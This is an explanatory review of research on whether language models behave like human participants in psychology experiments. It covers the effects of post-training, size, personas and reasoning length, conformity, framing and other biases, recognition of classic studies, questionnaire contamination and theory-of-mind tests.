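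Most of the other experiments ask for judgments that have no correct answer, so a model cannot be more accurate than people, although it can apply a rule more rigidly. In one experiment, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes on every run because all the numbers are odd. People also considered how close the numbers were, and only 18% of the 11 people who answered said yes.

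Some differences between models and people are mistakes by the models. When shown an object under a cloth, 97% of people correctly matched it to a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, apparently because the draped cloth had a flat top and what looked like legs. Wu and colleagues picked this example from the largest disagreements, so it doesn't indicate how common such errors are.

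Reading is a clear case of better performance reducing likeness. People read unexpected words more slowly, and researchers predict reading times from a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. Better language models once predicted reading times more accurately, but *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) reports that the fit worsened steadily as size increased across four model sizes. Models also tend to underestimate how much difficult sentences slow people down. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), Oh and Linzen argue for making models worse at prediction so that they better represent human readers.

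CogGym could not have detected this effect, because it does not analyse response times. It also excludes repeated games, interaction between several participants, and tasks in which each choice affects what the participant sees next. The differences in exploration and cooperation that other researchers found in such tasks therefore do not affect its scores.

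## Do size, training and longer reasoning make models more human-like?

In recent years, developers have made language models larger, added more post-training, and let models write longer chains of reasoning before they answer. Most new models combine all three changes, so comparing an old model with a new one cannot show which change made the new one more or less human-like. Researchers can test one change by holding the other two fixed. For example, they can test post-training by comparing a base model with the assistant built from it.

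### Base models and their post-trained versions

Binz and colleagues made that comparison with Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments on topics such as risky choice, learning from rewards, memory, moral judgment and language. For each experiment, they set aside a tenth of the participants, up to 100 people, and scored Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on their sessions.

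They then calculated Cohen's *d* for each experiment, comparing the negative log-likelihoods of a base model and its post-trained version, and averaged the results. A positive figure means post-training made the model worse at predicting people. The averages by subject come from The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study.

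| Comparison with the base model | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (training to follow requests) | 0.11 |
| Training to reason | 0.14 |
| Training to read images | 0.07 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |
| Experiments on language processing | 0.18 |
| Experiments on reasoning | 0.12 |
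| Economic games | 0.06 |

The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, but not by much. Psychologists usually call even a *d* of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 means a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model is worse than one from its base model about 54% of the time. The gap in the Qwen family grew over generations in which the base models also improved, so it doesn't prove that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

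The best predictor of all was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an average score of 1.557. This means it typically assigned a probability of about 21% to what a person actually did, although some tasks, such as free word association, allow a huge number of answers. No base models of that size are available for the latest Qwen generations. Developers of closed models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini do not publish the base versions, so outsiders cannot check whether the same thing happened to the models most people use.

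Assistants normally receive text in a chat format that marks who is speaking, but Psych-201 consists of plain transcripts, so Binz and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own chat format. The instruction-tuned models did worse with it, especially in the Qwen3 family, so the plain format had not caused their disadvantage. The reasoning models could not write out any reasoning before each response in a transcript. Their result therefore shows how training to reason changed the probabilities they assign, but the test doesn't show how longer reasoning changes their answers.

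### Do post-trained models only become too certain?

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more probable while limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β),

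where β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, and a base model predicts exactly that. The table shows what happens if the training gives one of the two answers an extra reward equal to β.

| Model | Probability of A | Top choice matches the person | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 |
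| After a reward for A | 0.80 | 60% | 0.78 |
| After a reward for B | 0.36 | 40% | 0.80 |

Rewarding A makes the model overconfident, but A remains its top choice. Rewarding B, which might be the correct answer to a trick question that most people get wrong, also changes its top choice. The log-likelihood is almost equally bad in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

In Binz and colleagues' experiments with a fixed set of options, models' top choices matched people's choices less often after post-training. Greater certainty therefore cannot be the only cause of the gap, though the test does not show how much of the gap it explains.

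Binz and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest for language and reasoning because the stages of training have different goals. A base model is trained to model human language, so it should predict people well on tasks about words and sentences. It also learns from writing that contains traces of the shortcuts people use when they reason, but later training to reason rewards correct answers instead. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it by changing the rewards.

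### When the base model loses its advantage

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For each game, the researchers judged which model was better by how closely its probabilities correlated with people's decisions. They also tested the models on one-shot games and choices between lotteries.

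| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, all four types | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models did worse than post-trained models when the players had no shared history, but better once they had one. In negotiation and persuasion, base models also overtook post-trained models after the first round. The prompt format cannot explain base models' advantage in repeated games, because they still won about five times as often as post-trained models when both received identical text.

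Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to behave. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to that equilibrium than the base models'. In games with several rounds, people also retaliate, return favours and build reputations, and human raters may not reward such behaviour in an assistant's answers. The data do not show whether base models better predict the motives behind this behaviour or are just better at continuing a pattern from earlier rounds.

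The count of 213 to 22 overstates the evidence, because models from one family are not independent and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. The people in these games were also playing against language models, mostly without knowing it. Even so, the switch may help explain why Binz and colleagues found the smallest gap in economic games. Psych-201 includes both repeated and one-shot games, so opposite effects could partly cancel in the average.

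### Post-training can add human biases

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested three biases on models from 2020 to 2023. They found that instruction tuning often added human errors, although moving a model towards correct or approved answers should remove them.

For the certainty effect, one version of the question offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The other multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the $4,000 gamble in the first version means that

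0.20 × *u*(4,000) > 0.25 × *u*(3,000).

Multiplying both sides by four gives the same preference in the second version, so the many people who switch to the certain $3,000 are being inconsistent.

The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly worse third product makes people more likely to choose the product it resembles. Belief bias is the content effect on syllogisms, in which believable conclusions seem valid. For the first two biases, the score is the share of answers that choose the target option in the version meant to cause the bias, minus the share in the control version. For belief bias, the score is how much accuracy rises when belief supports the correct answer, compared with arguments about invented objects.

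| Bias | GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy resembling the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy resembling the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

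A base model can score near zero without reasoning well. GPT-3 chose the last product on the list almost every time, whatever the prices, and the GPT models that judged syllogisms more accurately were also more biased. As with the bat-and-ball question, which the small models failed to understand, a model may have to understand a problem before it can make the human mistake. When Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated example questions into the prompt, the base version of Mistral showed a certainty effect of 0.31, slightly more than its tuned version showed without examples. Instruction tuning may therefore have revealed this bias instead of creating it. The other base models stayed close to zero even with examples.

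*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, tested this by tuning two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own. The researchers repeated each combination three times with different random settings. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models tuned on the same instructions did. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

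However, the grouping was weak. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, sorting the models by base scored 0.10 and sorting them by instructions 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so their training text may not be the only reason for the difference. Tuning also didn't always strengthen biases. In OLMo, it raised belief bias on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53 but moved the certainty effect from 0.00 to −0.13, the opposite direction from people.

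Itzhak and colleagues' results and those of Binz and colleagues can both be true, because a model with a stronger bias does not always match people more closely. In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, 80% of people took the certain 3,000 and 35% took the 25% chance of it, a difference of 0.45. GPT-3.5's score of 0.67 is in the same direction but larger. A model can also have a realistic average bias while giving the same prediction for every individual. Bini and colleagues found that stronger models had more human-like preferences, but this finding concerned the direction of typical answers, not how well the models predicted each person's choice.

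### Describing the participant to the model

Persona prompting is meant to make a model more human-like without changing its training. Binz and colleagues placed an imaginary interview before each Psych-201 transcript, giving the real participant's age, gender, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available. The effect on predictions ranged from *d* = −0.02 (slightly worse) to *d* = 0.02 (slightly better). It was no larger in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

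Details such as age and education can help predict a group's responses while adding little to predictions about an individual. Suppose 70% of younger people and 50% of older people choose A, and the two groups are equally large. A model that ignores age and always gives A a probability of 0.6 has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.67. A model that uses each person's age and both percentages scores 0.65, which is only slightly better despite the 20-point difference between the groups. Psych-201 transcripts also include a participant's earlier responses, which may be more useful than age or education for predicting the next one.

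This is compatible with Wong and Maier's finding that personas brought replications of whole studies closer to the human results, because Wong and Maier measured results for groups. But personas do not reliably improve group predictions. Hu and colleagues asked versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and two DeepSeek models to predict the answers of a particular demographic group instead of the general population. Every model's score fell, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points, and smallest for gender, at 1.2. Hu and colleagues had selected the questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

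Giving models a persona did not undo the effect of post-training in Shapira and colleagues' games. When the researchers told models to act as a naive, expert, fair-minded, selfish or emotional player, the base model still outperformed the post-trained one in at least 94% of comparisons for each persona.

### Longer reasoning

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment that slower thought can correct. If a model's written reasoning works like slower thought, longer reasoning should reduce bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 vignettes from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases.

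The seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. Kraishan capped reasoning at 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and ran each version of each vignette ten times, making 12,350 calls in all. The bias score is how far the answer shifts between the control and biased versions, as a share of the answer scale, and is positive if the shift is in the usual human direction.

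Reasoning models were no less biased than the models without reasoning. Their average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.031 larger (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so there may be no difference. The shift did not reliably shrink with more reasoning in any model.

The limits poorly predicted how much the models reasoned. Claude averaged 437 tokens at the lowest positive limit and only 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every positive limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits and typically used 1,300 to 1,600. Only Claude therefore provided a test of gradually increasing reasoning, and only over a narrow range. The results are weak evidence of what would happen if a model reasoned for many thousands of tokens.

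The type of bias mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

| Bias | Average shift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment (a relative of the sunk-cost effect) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

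Anchoring shifted answers about 1.6 points towards the anchor on an 11-point scale. Framing shifted them about twice as far, but in the opposite direction to the shift seen in people. Of the six biases tested, only these two had statistically significant effects after correction for multiple tests.

Even those two results need confirmation because they rest on only five vignettes per bias. Kraishan argues that a chance selection of vignettes would not have produced the same reversal in all seven models. But the models all answered the same five framing vignettes, built from one template, so a peculiarity of that template could have affected all of them in the same way. The benchmark's labels, rather than answers from people given these vignettes, also determined which direction counted as human.

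Kraishan also told the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Average anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015, which was less than a tenth of the effect and not quite statistically significant.

Longer reasoning also made little difference in wider tests of human-likeness. Hu and colleagues compared how models scored with more and less reasoning, using the same 100-point scale as before.

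| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

*OmniSimulator* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3 models that predicted the behaviour of individual users. In their written reasoning, the models often gave generic justifications without working out what the user might want. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated where people first click in an interface. The reasoning model GPT-5.2 varied its clicks more than GPT-4.1, as people do, but its answers to closed questions matched people's less well. The comparison changed both the model and the amount of reasoning, so it cannot separate their effects.

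Reasoning can also make a model too good at a task to resemble people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning raised every model's learning performance above the human level but had little effect on most other measures. In the simple two-machine bandit task, by contrast, more reasoning brought Gemini 2.5 Flash's directed exploration close to the human level. People explore deliberately in that task, so a model that plays it better can also behave more like them.

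### Why larger models can fit better while post-training hurts

Wu and colleagues found that larger models matched people's answers better in CogGym, but Binz and colleagues found that post-training, which nearly all well-known models undergo, made models worse at predicting people. The two studies made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared large assistants with small ones, since every model in CogGym except Centaur was instruction-tuned. Binz and colleagues compared each assistant with its own base model. A large assistant can therefore be more human-like than a small one but less human-like than its own base model.

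| Study | What varied | Tasks | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | size, among post-trained models | mostly everyday judgments, without feedback from earlier choices | squared correlation of average answers | larger models fit better |
| Binz and colleagues | post-training, within the same model | whole sessions, many with learning over repeated trials | log-likelihood of each response | post-training makes the fit worse |
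| Hu and colleagues | size and post-training | single survey questions, dilemmas and choices | distance between distributions of answers | larger models fit better; post-training helps large models on average |

The scores favour different models because log-likelihood penalises overconfidence that a squared correlation can miss. The tasks also affect the results. In everyday judgments, a small model may fail because it misunderstands the situation, a mistake that a larger model can avoid. Psych-201 contains many long sessions in which a model can use a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one, while CogGym has no such tasks.

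Hu and colleagues varied both size and training. Increasing Qwen2.5 from 32 billion to 72 billion parameters raised the base model's score from 12.3 to 13.3 and the assistant's from 23.8 to 27.6. The assistant scored higher at both sizes, but among smaller models the base version sometimes scored higher. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant scored −21.4, far worse than a uniform guess.

The assistants' advantage depended on how much people agreed. Across 13 pairs of models, Hu and colleagues compared the gain from post-training with the normalised entropy of people's answers, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. Post-training added up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76% to 24%. On questions that divided people more evenly, the base models were better.

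A statistical analysis of the same pairs split the effect of post-training into two parts. Less varied predictions lowered the assistants' scores by 1.7 points, while everything else about the training, probably including a better grasp of instructions, raised them by 6.5. Following instructions could also help the assistants more here than in Binz and colleagues' test, because here they stated percentages, whereas that test scored their token probabilities.

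The results from the two collections may also be consistent for newer models. Wu and colleagues found no clear improvement over time on text among models of the same size. Binz and colleagues found that base models were improving while the loss from post-training grew. If these last two trends roughly cancel out, newer assistants would show little progress, but neither team tested this directly.

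Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 54 open models on 13 paradigms in *CogBattery* and found that larger models scored differently from smaller ones but were not consistently closer to people. Like people, models doing the N-back task responded more often to lures (near-matches designed to cause mistakes) than to control items, but they gave far more false alarms than people on ordinary letters that did not match. When asked to bet on their answers, most models always placed the same bet, including some that answered accurately. Hagendorff and colleagues' results on trick questions suggest one reason why size has no consistent effect. As models become more capable, they can first understand enough to make a human mistake and later learn to avoid it.

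## Do models respond to the task or to a famous experiment they recognise?

Models trained on more text have usually also learned more psychology. Textbooks, papers and websites describe the classic experiments together with their results, so a model may have learned how people answered before a researcher gives it the task. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) compares three explanations for a human-like result: the model may generally tend to respond that way, recall the published result, or act out what it predicts a participant in that experiment would do.

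To separate these explanations, Bose built PsyAgentBench, which runs each experiment in four versions. The prompt either names the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presents the task as a routine exercise, and the task uses either the textbook material or invented content with the same structure, such as strings of made-up symbols in place of lines.

| Explanation | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
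|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing tendency | effect | effect | effect | effect |
| Recall of the published result | only if the model recognises it | no effect | effect | little or no effect |
| Acting out the experiment | only if the model recognises it | no effect | effect | effect |

The 41,904 trials come from seven paradigms, but Bose left two out of the main results because they did not work with models. Bose tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B only on conformity, and the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b on all of the other five paradigms. The next table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b without a persona.

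| Paradigm and measure | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: follows a wrong majority | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring: index from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing: difference between gain and loss versions | 2 points | 2 points | 62 points | 79 points | about 50 points |
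| Sunk cost: effect of earlier spending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 points |
| Minimal groups: refuses the task | 14.4% | 19.4% | 23.8% | 10.0% | – |

### Following a wrong majority

In Asch's line-judging task, people went along with the group on roughly a third of the trials in which everyone else named the same wrong line. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies.

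gpt-oss-120b followed the group on 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and on none when it didn't. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then said that it would go with the consensus, so it had not misjudged the lines. The two Llama models followed the group on at most 1% of trials, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

The result for gpt-oss-120b fits acting out better than the other explanations. A standing tendency to conform would also have appeared in the versions that did not name the experiment. Recall may explain why the effect was larger with lines than with symbols, but the model still conformed on 39.2% of the symbol trials, for which there was no published result to recall. The model also did not reproduce what Asch found, since most of his participants' answers were correct even when the group was wrong.

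Llama 3.3 70B behaved more like a model recalling a particular study, but only after Bose added a persona that "values group harmony highly". When the prompt also named the experiment, Llama followed the group on 46.2% of line trials and 3.8% of symbol trials. With the same persona, gpt-oss-120b followed the group on 96.7% of line trials and 85.8% of symbol trials. Familiarity was not the only difference between the two tasks, because the symbols were also harder for the Llama models, which got up to 10% of them wrong when answering alone.

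Naming an experiment in the prompt may itself act as an instruction. The phrase "conformity experiment" names the behaviour being measured, so a cooperative assistant may conform because of that word, without recognising Asch's experiment. Bose proposes mislabelling the experiment, such as calling the line task an anchoring study, to see whether models follow the name or the task, but has not run this test.

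### Conformity without the name

Models sometimes follow a group even when the prompt does not name the experiment. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models a text version of the line task and eight sets of questions on knowledge and logic. Seven other participants gave the same wrong answer to each question. On questions they had answered correctly alone, the models switched to the group's answer 13.3% of the time on average.

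On the line task, all five models with eight billion parameters or fewer switched more than 32% of the time, the human rate that Soffer and colleagues take from Asch. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, never followed the group in Bose's unnamed version. Task difficulty probably explains the difference. Soffer and colleagues drew the lines as rows of equals signs, whereas one of Bose's transcripts gives a line's length as a number, which is easier to compare.

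Some of the switching may have been random guessing rather than conformity. The two smallest models averaged 48% correct on the line task when they answered alone, and guessing among three lines gives 33%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, about half of their correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses again will sometimes pick the group's answer by chance.

Larger models also follow a group when several answers are reasonable. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times each. It then chose between words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

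| Word chosen by ten other participants | Rise in the model's choice of that word |
|---|---|
| one the model had often written itself | 49 points |
| one it had never written, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| one it had never written, with some of the same meaning | 24 points |
| one it had never written, far in meaning | 0 points |

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along with a group to fit in. Asch made the correct line obvious so that others' answers would carry little information. The sentences often had more than one good answer, so a model could reasonably give weight to what others chose. These results suggest that models generally tend to use other people's answers when the right one is uncertain. That is compatible with Bose's finding that an unnamed group had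 no effect on an easy task.

This tendency differs from the human one. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, average conformity was almost the same with one ally (14.1%) as without (13.3%). The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the allies approached or reached a majority.

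### Anchoring, framing and sunk costs

Naming the experiment made almost no difference to anchoring, so Bose's anchoring results don't support the idea that models act out experiments they recognise. On general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index for gpt-oss-120b was zero. On invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01 for every persona, so the model practically repeated the anchor.

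Relying on the anchor may not be a bias here, because it was the only information the model had about a commodity that does not exist. People anchor even when they have some relevant knowledge, so a fair comparison would need questions on which the model also knows something but not the exact answer. Bose has not yet tested any such questions.

For the textbook version of the framing test, Bose used Tversky and Kahneman's choice between two programmes for saving patients. Without the name, gpt-oss-120b nearly always took the sure option in both the gain and loss versions. With the name, it took the sure option 99.4% of the time in the gain version and 37.5% in the loss version. The difference was even larger in an invented scenario about a logistics failure.

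If the model was only recalling the published percentages, it should have shown the larger effect on the textbook problem. The model may instead have learned that framing experiments generally produce a gap between gains and losses, then applied that rule to new content. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so a peculiarity of either could have caused the larger effect on invented content.

A persona described as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the framing effect in the named versions, to −32 points on the textbook problem and −46 on the invented one. The same persona also changed the model's choices on the unnamed problem, where it gambled about half the time. The reversal therefore may not come only from the model recognising the expected answers and choosing against them.

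Mentioning sunk costs changed how often the model continued a failing project by less than two percentage points in each of the 12 combinations of name, content and persona. An experiment's name is therefore not always enough to produce its textbook result. However, the vignettes made the normative answer explicit by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so a more balanced decision would be a stronger test.

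Bose ran only the conformity paradigm on more than one model, so the different patterns in the other four could be specific to gpt-oss-120b.

### Minimal groups

Henri Tajfel and colleagues introduced the minimal-group paradigm around 1970 to find out how little it takes to make people favour their own group. They sorted participants by something trivial, such as a preference for one abstract painter over another, and had them divide rewards between members of the two groups. People tended to give more to their own group.

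Bose gave gpt-oss-120b the same kind of task, using either groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky or nonsense groups assigned by a coin flip. The model often refused. Naming the study increased refusals for the painter groups but reduced them for the nonsense groups, perhaps because the name made it clearer that the fictional task was a harmless exercise. Giving the model either an agreeable or a disagreeable persona cut refusals to below 5%. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as unreadable replies because they contained curly apostrophes.

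Refusals make the remaining answers hard to interpret. In the named version with painter groups, the replies that divided the points had a favouritism index of about 0.23, where 0 is an even split and 1 gives everything to the model's own group. The model refused 23.8% of the time. The index across all trials would have been about 0.18 if the model had split the points evenly instead of refusing, and about 0.41 if it had given everything to its own group. The human figure of about 0.35 lies within that range, so we cannot tell from these data whether the model favoured its group less than people do.

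Even among models that take part, favouritism depends on whether they can keep something for themselves. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. Seeing the group labels increased GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism by 6.2 points when it could not keep any points, but by only 1.8 when it could. The effect also shrank in every other OpenAI model that had shown a large one. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that keeps four points has only six left to divide. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly in both versions.

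Chen then gave the OpenAI models made-up records of earlier rounds. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the records showed both groups treating everyone equally, and it reversed when they showed the model's own group favouring the other group. The models mostly copied the behaviour in the records, whereas a model that simply recalled the textbook result would have favoured its own group in every case.

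The two paradigms that Bose excluded failed for other reasons. One tested whether receiving a favour makes someone more willing to help in return. The agreeable persona always helped and the disagreeable one almost never did, with or without a favour, so the favour had no room to affect the result. The other tested false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose compared each estimate with the actual share among repeated runs of the same model. Those runs agreed with one another far more than people do, so the model seemed to underestimate agreement even when its estimates would have been reasonable for people.

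### Does recognising a study improve the fit?

Wu and colleagues directly tested whether models recognise experiments. They gave models without web access anonymised instructions, questions and up to 40 sample trials from 175 CogGym experiments, and asked which paper each experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 experiments, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five.

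They then checked whether a model matched people better on experiments where its guess was closer to the real title. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant, and the other two models had similar figures. A correlation that small would explain about 1% of the variation in fit, but the sample is too small to rule out a correlation of about 0.26.

This result and Bose's can both be true because Bose told models which experiment they were in, while Wu and colleagues measured whether models could work it out. When Bose did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120b showed no conformity and almost no framing effect, even with textbook material. If it recognised those tasks, recognition alone did not make it reproduce the classic results.

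A model can learn how to behave in Asch's experiment from one sentence about its result, but CogGym compares patterns of average answers across many questions. A model could know a paper's title and main finding without knowing those averages.

CogGym's prompts also describe every model as a participant in a cognitive science experiment. If this makes models behave as participants are expected to, it could affect their responses to recognised and unrecognised studies equally, in which case the correlation would not reveal the effect.

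Asking a model for a paper's title can also fail to reveal that it knows the results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers gave a model the paper's reference and main claim and asked for the published effect size. They flagged a study as possibly contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published Cohen's *d*. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses, but the test at least checks for knowledge of the result, which could influence a replication.

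A model may have partly memorised a figure even when it declines to recall it. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), three models declined all 180 requests to recall published survey figures when "unknown" was an option. When the researchers removed that option, two of the models' estimates were off by an average of 7.1 and 7.3 points, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 when an ordinary prompt asked for estimates. The smaller errors could come from weak memories of the figures, though the researchers could not establish this.

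### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are especially easy to recognise and act out because their questions often reveal what they measure. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires covering personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
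|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs a question from its number (similarity, up to 1) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general description of the trait |
| Supplies a missing keyword | 39% | 79% | – |
| Identifies the trait a question measures (score up to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Chooses an answer to reach a target score (average error) | 0.45 points | 0.10 points | 1.73 points for random answers on a five-point scale |

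For the last test, Han and colleagues gave the model a question, the trait it measured and a target score. To score 5 out of 5 for extraversion on a question about being reserved, for example, a model has to disagree strongly, because agreement counts against the trait. GPT-5 made no errors on the 44-question personality test.

Only some of these results are evidence of memorisation. A model can infer from the meaning of "extraversion" that a reserved person has less of it, even if the questionnaire was not in its training data. On average, the questions the models reconstructed were no closer to the originals than a general description of the trait was. GPT-5's success at filling in missing keywords is stronger evidence that it had memorised the wording, though context could have helped it guess some of them.

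A model's ability to produce a chosen score, whether it comes from memory or understanding, makes its questionnaire results hard to trust as a description of its behaviour. This ability does not show that models choose their scores strategically when nobody asks them to, a question Han and colleagues left for later research.

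## How much do the results depend on wording and format?

If a model solves a classic task only because it has learned that kind of text, a small change to the text should make it fail. Binz and Schulz relied on this idea when they altered vignettes, and so did Bose when inventing materials. Researchers have argued most about such changes in false-belief tests, which psychologists use to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe.

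### The mislabelled bag

In the unexpected-contents task, an experimenter shows a child a crayon box that turns out to hold sweets, then asks what someone who has not looked inside will think it holds. To answer "crayons", the child has to ignore what they know is inside.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote versions of this task for language models. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag, cannot see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". It also did well on a second task, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The correct answer is that John will look for the cat in the basket. Early in 2023, Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds.

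In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed false-belief stories so that the false belief no longer made sense. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer that fitted the original story.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's preferred answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
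| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
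| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Wording and spacing also affected GPT-3.5's answers. When the story about the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%. Ullman had first reported a failure on this version too, then traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had raised the probability of "chocolate" from 36% to 53%.

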